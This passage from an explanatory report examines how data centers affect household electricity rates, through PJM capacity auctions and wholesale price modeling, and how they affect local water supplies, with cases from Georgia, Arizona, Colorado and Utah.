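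The data center industry cites the consulting firm E3's review of 11 studies. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the review and read it before publication. The review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), reports no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers under existing rates. Two of the studies it relies on are E3's own. One, for Virginia's legislature, found that data centers were paying their proper share of costs there. The other looked at Amazon data centers and is the source of the figure of a $3.4 million surplus per site.

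Even if E3 is right, data centers could have increased bills, because their demand can raise the market price even when they pay their full share. According to the review, growing demand was linked to smaller price increases in much of the country, but not in the PJM region. Wholesale costs can also rise before retail rates do, and *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper, estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 3 to 5% nationally.

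### What residents can tell from their own bills

None of these percentages can be applied to a particular town. The Georgia Tech figure of 3.6% is an average for places where the typical first data center was 10 megawatts, and the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, would draw 140 times as much. The campus could raise rates by more if the utility has to build a lot for it, or lower them if it pays well for capacity that already exists. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* also notes that utilities divide costs differently among households, businesses and large customers, so two identical data centers could affect household bills differently.

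The EPRI result also does not establish a developer's claim to a county board that a new data center will lower bills, because it describes averages across states before 2025. The developer would need to show that the local utility has spare capacity, or that the data center will pay for whatever the utility has to add.

These studies give a customer of a large investor-owned utility outside PJM little reason to blame data centers for most of a bill increase before 2025. Wildfires, storms, gas prices or old equipment are more likely causes, depending on the state. A customer of a small cooperative that buys most of its power on the market has more reason to suspect data centers, though the average effect was still small.

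Forecasts of demand from planned data centers have already raised capacity prices in PJM, so NCEA is wrong to argue that planned data centers "cannot be blamed for what has already occurred" there. The argument can also be wrong elsewhere, if regulators let a utility start charging customers for a new plant or line before the data center that needs it is running.

The best place for a resident to look is the utility's latest rate case, the public proceeding in which it asks regulators for more money. The filings usually show how much of the request is for storm repairs, local wires, transmission and power plants, and how the utility wants to divide the total among its customers. A state consumer advocate, where there is one, can ask which of the new lines the utility would have built without data centers. A rate case won't show the effect on wholesale prices, because the utility passes those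 on to customers in a separate part of the bill.

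## What data centers add to wholesale costs and future bills

In the PJM region, wholesale power prices rose 76% in the first quarter of 2026, with capacity costs up 398% and transmission costs up about 5%, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. The effect of data centers is easiest to measure in capacity costs, because PJM's market monitor can rerun the capacity auction without them.

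### From a demand forecast to a monthly charge

PJM's auction works in five steps:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the year it is buying for, including the data centers that utilities expect to connect by then.
2. It adds a reserve large enough that it expects a shortage on only one day in ten years. The current target is 20%.
3. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price. PJM counts each plant at the output it expects when the grid is under most stress, which is usually less than the plant's maximum.
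4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It will pay more per megawatt when supply falls short of the target, and every plant it accepts gets the same price.
5. PJM bills the companies that supply electricity, based on their customers' demand at the busiest times, and those companies pass the charge on.

At the fourth step, a data center in Virginia can affect a household in New Jersey, because a slightly higher demand forecast can raise the price a lot when supply is scarce.

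In its most recent auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion over 365 days. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) cautions that customers won't necessarily pay the full amount, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

For a home that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, capacity costs $297 a year, or about $25 a month, at $325 per megawatt-day. At the 2024/25 price, before the surge, it would have cost $26 a year.

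| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt per day | Yearly cost for a home drawing 2.5 kW at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $26 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $246 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $300 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $304 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $297 |

The big increase in the charge reached customers in June 2025. The July 2026 result will keep the charge near its current level until May 2029.

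The comparison with 2024/25 is also a little unfair, because that was the cheapest year in PJM's table, which starts in 2018/19. In 2018/19 the price was about $165, and the same home would have paid $150. The new price is 11 times the lowest price in those years but only about twice the highest.

Businesses pay too. An energy company executive estimated in Utility Dive that the monthly capacity charge for an industrial customer using 10 megawatts will probably rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

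### How the monitor arrives at $6.3 billion

Joseph Bowring, the head of the market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction. He attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers.

The monitor gets these figures by keeping the power plants' actual offers, removing data centers from the demand forecast and calculating what the auction would have cost. The result for July is about $10.1 billion.

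People sometimes describe the same $6.3 billion as an increase of more than 60%, because it is 38% of what customers will pay and 62% of what they would have paid without data centers. The two percentages are easy to mix up, as when Utility Dive reported that the December 2025 auction would have cost "$9.9 billion, or 38%, higher" without a price cap. The $9.9 billion is 38% of the uncapped total, so the auction would have cost 60% more.

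Without data centers, the home in the table would have saved at most $114 a year, or $9.50 a month. That limit assumes PJM would have spent $10.1 billion on the same amount of capacity, at a price of about $200. PJM would have needed less capacity, so the price would probably have been somewhat higher. The household would then have saved less than 38% of its capacity charge, because data centers also buy capacity and would pay part of the $6.3 billion.

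In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that hadn't been built but could open by June 2027. Existing data centers add little in this calculation because the grid had enough power plants to serve them. The forecast growth used up the spare capacity and raised the price.

Customers pay the higher price even if those data centers open late or never open. E&E News reports that the monitor would prefer a queue in which large data centers wait to connect until there is enough capacity for them.

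The monitor's method has two weaknesses. It assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers. Some old plants might have closed years ago if nobody had expected demand to grow, and the price without data centers would then have been higher than in the rerun. The method also attributes the whole shortage to data centers, although all customers contribute to it. Removing the same amount of air-conditioning demand would lower the price just as much. Singling out data centers makes sense mainly because their demand is new.

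### Other explanations for the high price

By the monitor's figures, the July price would have been around $200 even without data centers, seven times the 2024/25 price. This is partly because PJM changed how it rates power plants. The capacity on offer fell from about 149,000 megawatts for 2024/25 to about 136,000 for 2025/26, even though Dominion's territory had rejoined the auction. PJM attributes some of that drop to the new ratings. A plant rated at fewer megawatts generates as much as before, but PJM has to buy capacity from more plants to reach its target.

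Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that the main causes of higher costs are the auction's design and PJM's modeling. They rebuilt PJM's model of how much capacity it needs and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own grid model, so it benefits if people distrust PJM's. Beer and colleagues, in their review for the data center industry, also treat data centers as one of several causes.

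These explanations overlap. When supply is scarce, either a lower forecast or a more generous rating of power plants could sharply reduce the price. Neither estimate disproves the other, but adding the $12 billion to the monitor's $29.4 billion would count much of the same savings twice.

### The price cap and the missing power plants

Governors and PJM agreed on a temporary price cap after the first jump, and the last three auctions have all cleared at that cap. In PJM's simulation of the July auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the territory of ComEd, the utility that serves northern Illinois. Total charges would have been $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than with the cap. The home in the table would have paid $506 a year in most places and $709 in ComEd's territory.

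The cap also makes data centers look less expensive than they are. In the first of the four auctions, which had no cap, the monitor attributed nearly two thirds of the charges to them. Its July share is only 38%, partly because the price could not go above $325. If the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion with data centers and no cap, and $10.1 billion without data centers, their share would again have been about two thirds. (This combines PJM's simulation with the monitor's, so it is only a rough figure.)

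In PJM's simulation, customers would have paid an extra $13.3 billion without the price cap, and only 77 more megawatts would have been added, about enough to serve one small data center. PJM warns, however, that a cap can discourage investment in power plants. It notes that the simulation uses the offers owners actually made, and it doesn't know what they would have offered if there had never been a cap. An owner deciding whether to build a plant also considers prices over the next 20 years, which one simulated auction can't show.

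Even with the high prices, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its target in July, leaving it with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM (2026) says this increases risk but won't necessarily lead to blackouts. Its chief executive, David Mills, said that demand "continues to grow faster than electricity supply". PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributed a similar shortfall in the previous auction to "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply-chain problems.

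New and upgraded power plants contributed only 525 megawatts in the July auction, down from 774 in the previous one. The July figure is a little over a third of what the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, would draw. Most of the growth in supply came from PJM crediting existing plants with more capacity and from plants that were not in the previous auction.

New Jersey's utilities depend on PJM's markets for their supply, and average power bills in the state had risen by 17 to 20% in 2025. The legislature directed the state's utility regulator to investigate whether PJM's capacity auction was securing enough power, and at the lowest possible cost. In August 2026, the regulator's staff published *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the auction used to secure enough power at fairly low prices but can't do so under current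 conditions.

They give two main reasons. Permits, siting and a worldwide shortage of equipment for gas plants keep developers from building quickly. Many developers also don't want to build, because the auction guarantees a price for only one year and they have to guess whether the forecast data centers will appear and what rules PJM will use by the time a plant opens. PJM's payments may be "neither sufficiently high nor sufficiently durable" to get plants built.

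The rules also keep changing. PJM had planned to start taking offers for its backstop purchase on September 30 but postponed it, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

Longer contracts would reassure developers, but someone would have to keep paying if demand for AI fell. Lahvis and colleagues warn against putting that risk on existing customers. They say data centers are the main cause of the current danger of shortages, and they want reforms to make data centers bear the costs and risks of serving them.

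In the meantime, high prices give owners of old plants a reason to keep them open. Even so, coal capacity in the auction fell by 2,941 megawatts in July, mostly because plants closed or switched to gas.

### The auction scheduled for December 9

PJM plans to hold its next auction on December 9, 2026, for the year that begins in June 2029. On August 28, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in that auction in its letter *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM is checking utilities' data center forecasts more strictly this year, but it usually finishes the new forecast in February, which would be after the auction. The office also pointed to the "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers", which could mean fewer get built than utilities expect.

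By November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor were asking PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Advocates in five states also took the request to FERC. PJM and its board answered that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive (Focal News, December 2, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*).

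The cap limits what customers pay, but it also means that a slightly lower forecast wouldn't save them money. The uncapped price in July was so far above $325 that PJM could have cut its forecast somewhat and still charged $325. A delay would save money only if the new forecast removed most of the shortfall, which is possible because utilities have already lowered some of their forecasts.

December's auction is the last of the four the cap covers. Without an extension or a lot of new supply, the charge for the home in the table could rise from about $25 a month to $40 or more starting in June 2030.

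### The Dallas Fed's estimate of energy prices

Data centers also raise the price of the electricity itself. Owen Kay, Robert Reaser and Reid Taylor estimate this effect in *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper. They rank power plants by running cost and find the most expensive one needed in each hour, with and without data centers. That plant's running cost sets the price.

Their March 2026 version estimated the increase so far at 2 to 6% and projected an increase of 20 to 50% by 2028. News coverage of the 50% figure should have noted that it assumed companies would build every proposed data center and run it at full power all the time. The researchers called that case highly improbable.

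The October revision of *Processing Power* raises the paper's estimate of how much data centers have already increased wholesale electricity prices and lowers its projection of future increases. It estimates that prices had risen by 6.9% nationally and 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025 because of data centers. In the researchers' preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028.

The new version lets 23 regional markets trade electricity with each other, within the limits of the transmission lines between them. The March version held that trade fixed, so a region with many data centers had to power them from its own plants. Trade lets cheaper plants elsewhere supply some of that power, which may be why the forecast fell. It also spreads part of the increase to places with few data centers.

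The researchers' rule of thumb is that energy makes up about half of a retail electricity price. A 12.3% wholesale increase would add about 6% to a household's rate, or $9 a month on a $150 bill. Customers are already paying about $5 of that because of the 6.9% increase by 2025.

Roughly half of the extra money goes to power plants whose costs haven't changed. Where a regulated utility owns the plants, its customers should eventually get this money back through their rates. Households whose utilities buy all their power on the market don't get it back.

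The model covers only the hourly cost of generating electricity, so the PJM capacity charge is extra. It also leaves out new power lines, which could raise bills, and the sharing of existing fixed costs among more customers, which could lower them. The March version treated the supply of new plants as an input, so high prices couldn't attract more of them. This assumption is reasonable through 2028 because plants take a long time to connect, but it would exaggerate price increases in a longer forecast. If companies build fewer wind and solar farms than planned, the increases will be larger.

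### Texas, if every announced project is built

Texas had the second-most data center capacity in the country, but the March version of *Processing Power* found that data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices there. The researchers think this is probably because Texas built more new supply than any other state.

Much more demand may be coming. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed each of 371 Texas data-center projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, on a model of the state's grid. They used the model to find the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and power lines to serve the projects, then calculated wholesale prices and transmission charges from May to October using the weather of five past years.

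In the main case, with 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. Household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The wholesale market accounted for 68% of that increase and transmission charges for the rest.

| Case | Added cost per kWh | Added to a month's bill at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| New gas plants allowed beside the data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
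| Range across the five weather years | 1.28 to 2.26 cents | $12.80 to $22.60 |
| Data centers left out when dividing transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |

A Texas home that runs its air conditioning hard could use twice as much electricity as the table assumes and pay twice the increase.

The second row supports the idea that data centers should bring their own power. Gas plants near the data centers cut the wholesale part of the increase by more than half, because the electricity no longer had to travel over crowded lines. They hardly reduced the transmission charge, since the grid still needed reinforcing in case a line failed. The benefit also depends on what the plants cost. When they were assumed to be 25% more expensive, the model's solution was again to build more power lines.

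The scenario in the last row could happen if data centers cut their demand during the four summer peaks that Texas uses to divide transmission costs. They would then avoid most of those charges, and other customers would pay more even though the grid would cost the same.

The main case probably overstates demand. It assumes that companies build every announced project and run it at 90% of capacity on average, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley estimate that data centers use, on average, about 50% of the connection they request. A smaller build-out would not reduce the cost in proportion. The wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents with all of the announced demand and still 0.67 cents with a quarter of it. That result depends partly on how the model treats the few hours when prices exceed the state's limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

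Pricing those scarce hours with a method closer to the one Texas uses gives a wholesale increase of 0.81 cents with 2023 weather, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. Zhou and colleagues say their results are not forecasts of actual bills. The model also leaves out winter, although the state's worst recent power crisis came in February 2021. Households on fixed-price contracts would see any increase only when they renewed.

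### The 29% projection

Salon's June article quoted Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University as projecting a much larger increase, of up to 29% nationally by 2030 and almost 60% in areas such as northern Virginia. These figures are the top of a range, and their effect on bills depends heavily on whether they refer to retail rates or wholesale energy costs. On a $150 household bill, a 29% increase in the full retail rate would add about $44, while a 29% increase in wholesale energy costs would add about half that.

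Johnson also contributed to a 2025 report, led by Cameron Wade, that modeled which power plants the country would build as data centers and cryptocurrency mining grew. Kay, Reaser and Taylor criticize it for assuming fixed growth rates in computing demand instead of using records of individual projects. Their 12.3% figure is safer for a resident to quote at a county hearing, as long as the resident makes clear that it refers to wholesale prices in 2028.

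### Spare capacity before 2025, scarcity since

EPRI's finding that data centers lowered household rates uses data that end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. It therefore conflicts with these projections less than it seems to. From 2018/19 to 2024/25, every PJM auction left the region with more reserve than its target, so a new data center could use existing plants and help pay for the grid. The last two auctions each left PJM's reserve more than five percentage points below target.

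Spare capacity ran out at different times in different places. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) suggests that 2025 may have been the year data centers began to outpace some regional grids.

Sharing fixed costs with data centers can still lower household bills during a shortage, but only if the saving exceeds the increase from higher market prices. In the PJM example, data centers added up to $9.50 a month to a household's capacity charge. The average New Jersey household pays about $36 a month for transmission, the part of the grid that data centers share most directly. That charge would have to fall by about a quarter to offset a $9.50 increase.

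*AI for AI* (2026) models how data centers and new power plants affect market prices. It predicts that rising wholesale prices will matter more to existing customers than the sharing of fixed costs. That seems likely in PJM for the next few years, but the paper doesn't test this prediction because its model doesn't include retail rates. It leaves the comparison of the two effects for later work.

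The prediction is less certain where utilities own most of the power plants they use. The added cost there is mainly for new plants, and state regulators can assign much of it to the data centers that need them.

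## Whether data centers drain local water supplies

A data center in Virginia can raise power bills in New Jersey, but its water use mostly affects people who share its pipes, river or aquifer, so national totals are a poor guide to any one town. American data centers withdraw about 0.2% as much water as the country's public water systems do, and some use almost none for cooling. But Google's data centers have used a quarter of one Oregon city's water, and a developer in Georgia asked for more water than the county could supply.

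A data center's effect on a town's water supply depends mostly on its cooling system and on how much water that system needs on the hottest day of the year.

### Cooling systems and the water they use

The sealed loops that cool AI chips use up almost no water themselves. The liquid either runs through plates on the chips (direct-to-chip cooling) or fills a tank around the whole server (immersion cooling).

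Data centers with evaporative cooling use most of their water to remove heat from the building. Dry coolers don't evaporate water, but they can't cool the coolant below the outdoor temperature, so many newer data centers combine the two methods and evaporate water only in hot weather. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that these combined systems typically use water for 5 to 15% of the year, or up to 40% in hotter climates.

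Liquid cooling saves water indirectly. Liquid-cooled servers can run on a loop at around 104°F, compared with about 84°F for air-cooled ones, so outside air alone can cool the loop on more days.

The industry measures water use in liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computers use. Figures for 2024 from twelve operators ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters. The average was 0.55 for five large technology companies and 0.65 for seven companies that rent out data center space. The table applies typical figures from Han and colleagues to computers drawing a constant 100 megawatts.

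| Cooling system | Liters consumed per kWh, yearly average | Gallons withdrawn on an average day | Gallons a town should reserve for the hottest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.2 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Dry cooling, with evaporation in hot weather | 0.15 | 130,000 | 1 million, or 500,000 with the newest liquid-cooled servers |
| Dry cooling all year | Almost none | Kitchens and bathrooms only | Kitchens and bathrooms only |

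Switching from cooling towers to the mixed system would cut yearly water use by almost 90%, but it would cut the water capacity a town has to reserve by only 60%. In a hot climate, a data center could need more than 5 million gallons on the hottest day.

Data centers that use less water for cooling usually use more electricity. In Nevada, a company's mostly dry-cooled data center used 6 to 10% more electricity over a year than another of its data centers that relied on evaporation, for the same amount of computing power. Companies also cite electricity savings of 25 to 35% from evaporative cooling. But at the five large technology companies, cooling and everything else besides the computers use only about a tenth of the electricity over a year, so savings that large must come on hot days or in less efficient buildings.

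The grid is also most likely to run short of power on hot days. A town in the PJM region that insists on dry cooling protects its own water but slightly increases the demand that sets everyone's capacity price.

### How much water data centers use nationally

Data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and could consume 38 to 73 billion by 2028, according to EPA figures quoted in *America’s data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price* (Gioino, 2026). Han and colleagues estimate that data centers withdrew about 27 billion gallons in 2024 and consumed about 21 billion of that. By 2030, data centers could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year, or about half as much if efficiency improves by 10% annually.

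| Water user | Withdrawals, million gallons a day |
|---|---|
| US data centers, 2024 | 74 |
| US data centers, 2030 (projected) | 118 to 402 |
| New York City | About 1,000 |
| All US public water systems | 35,400 |
| US crop irrigation | About 105,000 |

Farmers withdraw roughly 1,400 times as much water for irrigation as data centers do for cooling. (The irrigation figure is calculated from its share of national withdrawals.) The comparison is fair for the country as a whole, but a data center can still strain a local supply, because a Georgia town whose treatment plant is at capacity can't draw on irrigation water in California.

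Comparisons with golf courses are less useful because drinking water makes up about 10% or less of the water they use, while most data centers take treated drinking water from a public system. A golf course might use more water than a data center without drawing on the same treatment plant.

Data centers also evaporate about three quarters of the water they take, while homes consume only 5 to 15% of theirs and return most of the rest through the sewers. That brings data centers' share of the water consumed from public systems to about 1.4% in 2024, and to 4 to 7% in 2030 if efficiency doesn't improve.

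Some estimates of data centers' water use are much larger because they include water used at power plants. Power plants account for about 42.5% of US water withdrawals, though most of that water isn't drinking water and the plants return most of it. If data centers' share of that water matched their 4.7% share of electricity, it would come to almost 5 billion gallons a day, more than 60 times what they withdraw for cooling.

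A widely quoted Texas estimate probably mixes the two. Gioino reported that the Houston Advanced Research Center put the state's data center water use at 49 billion gallons in 2025 and up to 399 billion by 2030. The 2025 figure alone is more than Han and colleagues estimate for data center cooling in the whole country that year.

Barringer's *Thirsty for power and water, AI-crunching data centers sprout across the West* repeats a magazine's claim that nearly 60 data centers in Phoenix use 177 million gallons of water a day. That figure looks wrong, as it is more than twice the national estimate for 2024. Barringer also reports that Phoenix data centers draw 1.5 gigawatts, so they would use nearly 19 liters per kilowatt-hour, about twice the highest monthly rates that Han and colleagues cite for Arizona. A figure from nearby Goodyear is more believable: one data center there uses about 56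 million gallons a year, as much as 670 households.

### Why the hottest day matters most

A water utility has to size its treatment plant, pumps and mains for the day of highest demand, which usually comes during a heat wave, when evaporative cooling at data centers also uses the most water.

Planning records for one Wisconsin data center, which *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's, show an extreme gap between average and peak water demand. They list average use of about 23,000 gallons a day and a request for 700,000 gallons on the peak day. The cooling system would need water for the non-AI servers for at most 480 hours a year.

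At 300 gallons a day per household, the data center would use as much water as 77 homes on an average day and 2,300 homes on its peak day. In the EPA's last national survey of spare capacity, from 2006, systems serving between 3,301 and 10,000 people could treat an average of 680,000 gallons more than they needed on their busiest day. If the data center connected to a typical system of that size, its peak-day demand would exceed the spare capacity by 20,000 gallons.

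The survey is old, but Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse today, because utilities usually expand only as fast as their populations grow. Even a utility with enough treated water might need a bigger pump or main to deliver it.

The city utility in Lebanon, Indiana, has agreed to supply a 1-gigawatt data center in a new industrial district with up to 8 million gallons of water a day. That is unusually large compared with the agreements for other customers there.

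| Customer in the Lebanon district | Average day, gallons | Peak day, gallons | Peak divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 11,400 | 34,200 | 3.0 |
| Housing development | 193,500 | 288,000 | 1.5 |
| Drug factory | 1.58 million | 1.68 million | 1.1 |
| Data center | 1.27 million or less (estimate) | 8 million | At least 6.3 |

The data center's agreement lists an average of 4 million gallons. Han and colleagues consider that figure a placeholder and base the lower estimate on water use at the company's existing data centers. On either figure, the data center's peak is nearly a third of the 25 million gallons a day that the new supply project will add. The full supply isn't due until 2031, so the data center may have to run below capacity until then.

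### Where data centers have strained a water system

Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total. In West Des Moines, Iowa, a large data center was the water utility's biggest customer in 2024 and 2025, even though it used relatively little in cooler months. In its peak month, it used 4.3 times its average. The utility had announced in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage".

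In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked in 2025 for about 6 million gallons of water a day, more than the county's existing system could supply. The county expects water rates to rise 33% over two years, compared with a typical 2% a year, unless it finds outside money for the expansion that data centers and other growth require.

Newton County residents have also blamed a Meta data center for private wells that ran low or filled with sediment. Meta told Fortune that a third-party study had found no connection. Meta commissioned the study, so residents have some reason to want another one, but well problems near a data center don't prove that the data center caused them.

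Loudoun County, Virginia, has avoided a water shortage despite having one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. The data centers served by Loudoun Water withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their busiest day in 2024, some of it reclaimed water. Han and colleagues estimate that these data centers would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons if they had all used evaporative cooling, while the utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022. Most of them use dry cooling, which reduces demand on the water system but increases demand on the power grid.

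### The unbilled water in Fayetteville, Georgia

In May 2026, residents of Fayetteville learned that a data center campus under construction had used more than 29 million gallons of water before the county billed for it. James Clifton, an attorney running for the county commission, had obtained a year-old letter from the water system to the developer, QTS. The letter described one meter installed without the utility's knowledge and another not linked to the company's account, according to *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026).

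The records fit a billing failure better than theft. The county was replacing 33,000 meters and thought it was reading one of QTS's meters electronically when it wasn't. In The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*, Administrator Steve Rapson said staff had inspected the installation. Vanessa Tigert, the water director who wrote the letter, said she hadn't found the inspection report and "may have hit 'send' too soon".

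QTS paid $147,474, and the county didn't fine it. At the construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, that payment would cover only about 23 million gallons, so the county may have charged a lower rate for some of the water.

Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) puts QTS's use over the past year at less than 1% of the 17.3 million gallons the system produces each day. That is roughly right. Rapson said QTS's monthly bills averaged $35,000 to $38,000 during peak construction. At the construction rate, that would buy about 180,000 to 195,000 gallons a day, or just over 1% of production. The unbilled water would be 1.4% of production if the bill for it covered about four months, as Tigert thought, or 0.5% if it covered about a year, as Gioino reports.

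The county also denies that the project lowered anyone's water pressure. Rapson said the person who complained had a problem with a private well, and QTS uses no groundwater. The county installed pressure monitors and has found no problem since, though the monitors can't show what the pressure was before the complaint.

In the letter, Tigert accused QTS of going well over the peak volume that staff had approved. The county now calls the letter unclear, and QTS says it stayed within its estimates. The county's statement doesn't give the approved peak, so residents can't check who is right.

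QTS used the water to mix concrete, control dust, wash trucks, supply thousands of workers and fill its cooling systems for the first time. The company expects each finished building to use about as much water as four households, because the cooling loop is sealed and doesn't rely on evaporation, but construction could continue for another three to five years. Clifton's complaint was partly about fairness, because the water system had asked residents to stop watering their lawns during a drought. County officials say they imposed no mandatory restrictions.

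In 2025, state officials found 40 wells without permits at QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The county sought a $20,000 fine.

### Tucson and reclaimed water

Tucson's dispute began with Project Blue, a pair of data centers proposed by the developer Beale Infrastructure. The project would have used an average of 1,910 acre-feet of water a year, or about 1.7 million gallons a day, though little of it would have been drinking water. That amount is more than four golf courses use, according to Smith (2025), in *Tucson deal*.

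Nearly all of the project's water would have been reclaimed water, which is mainly treated wastewater. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page puts the city's supply at 32,000 acre-feet a year, of which customers use about 40%. The project would have taken 6% of the supply, or about a tenth of the unused part. Beale would have paid for more than $100 million of pipes and other works, and for replacing every gallon it used.

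The plan had two weaknesses. The first data center would have used drinking water for cooling until an 18-mile pipeline was ready. The city expected that to take less than two years, but Government Technology reported it could take up to three. The draft agreement also capped the project's water use, but exceeding the cap would have led to extra charges rather than a cutoff.

Reclaimed water also has other uses. Tucson returns some of its unused supply to the ground and releases some into the Santa Cruz River, where it supports wildlife. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to both uses, although the city said its current habitat projects would not be affected. Using reclaimed water helps most where a town would otherwise lose it downstream, as Tucson does with a significant amount.

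The city council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025. Beale bought the land, just outside the city, from Pima County and agreed to use a sealed, air-cooled system. It now expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, about 1% of the original figure, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Filling the loop for the first time would take 1 to 3 million gallons, or 3 to 9 acre-feet.

Under the new plan, that water comes from two wells on the site. The state permits allow up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, three times what Beale would need even in a year when it filled the loop, so the permits alone don't limit the company to its estimate. The state's review found no effect on nearby wells.

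In April 2026, Tucson discovered that Beale's contractor had used a city construction meter to get two acre-feet of water, which it trucked to the site to control dust. The city revoked the meter on April 24, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*, and asked Beale to replace the water. Beale replied that the city had issued a permit. A city spokesman told Fortune that the document was an application to use the meter inside the water utility's service area, and that the contractor hadn't disclosed where the water was going.

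The water used for dust control was about a thousandth of what the original plan would have used in a year. But the council had voted not to supply any water, and the city found out only because a resident asked a staff member where the dust-control water came from.

### Lochbuie's five-year moratorium

Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, passed a five-year moratorium on AI data centers in the summer of 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* that it was the longest in the state. Mayor Jamie Jeffrey wrote the proposal after residents raised concerns at town board meetings about water, noise and pollution.

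In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), the mayor argues that one large data center can use as much water as the whole town, in a state that depends on mountain snow and an overburdened Colorado River. That could well be true of a large data center with cooling towers, but not of one with dry cooling, so a strict limit on water use could have addressed this concern without a moratorium. The limit would not have satisfied residents who also objected to the noise or saw few jobs in return for so much land.

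In April, commissioners in Weld County, which includes part of Lochbuie, voted 4–1 for a code that allows data centers in unincorporated areas but requires each to have proof of a water supply and a letter from the power company agreeing to serve it, according to Weld County (2026).

A moratorium also applies only within the town that adopts it. A developer soon proposed a data center in neighboring Brighton that could have affected the same regional water supply. The developer withdrew after Brighton residents objected, and in October the city council advanced its own one-year moratorium.

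### Ben Abbott's distinction in Utah

Ben Abbott, the ecologist who opposes Stratos but not Utah's 35 existing data centers, told New Lines Magazine that he had long urged people to "cool our heels about data centers". He said that before Stratos, no single user was to blame for the strain on the Great Salt Lake: "It was just 3 million people using too much water."

The two views are consistent. Most data centers run on a few megawatts, while the first plan for Stratos called for about 3,000 times as much power as an average data center. A cooling method that is harmless at the smaller size could use a great deal of water at Stratos.

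The early estimate of 50,000 acre-feet a year would have equaled about three quarters of the water that US data centers consumed for cooling in 2024. Abbott also doubts the developers' later figure of 987 acre-feet, and a rough calculation supports him. Even if the project's 7.5 gigawatts of power plants ran at half capacity on average, 987 acre-feet would allow only about 0.04 liters per kilowatt-hour generated.

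The Stratos figure is below 0.06 liters, the lowest company average that Han and colleagues found. That average covers only cooling, while the Stratos figure also has to cover the power plants. The developers might achieve it if nearly everything at the site used dry cooling, but they would need to show that their engines and turbines can run that way through a Utah summer.

### Who pays for the pipes

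New water capacity costs roughly $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030 if their efficiency doesn't improve, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. That isn't much when spread across the AI industry, but new capacity is a large expense for a town whose water system already needs repairs.

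An ordinary water bill wouldn't recover the cost of this capacity. The Wisconsin data center's 700,000 gallons of peak capacity would cost $7 million to $28 million at those prices, but at Fayette County's normal rate of about $3.23 per 1,000 gallons, its average use would bring in only about $27,000 a year. A utility therefore has to charge for the capacity itself, and state laws often require large users to pay a proportional share of upgrades.

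Companies have paid for some large projects:

- A technology company paid $25 million in Leesburg, Virginia, for water and sewer improvements that secured about 640,000 gallons a day.
- A company in Louisiana pledged up to $400 million for local water infrastructure, which will support evaporative cooling at its data centers.
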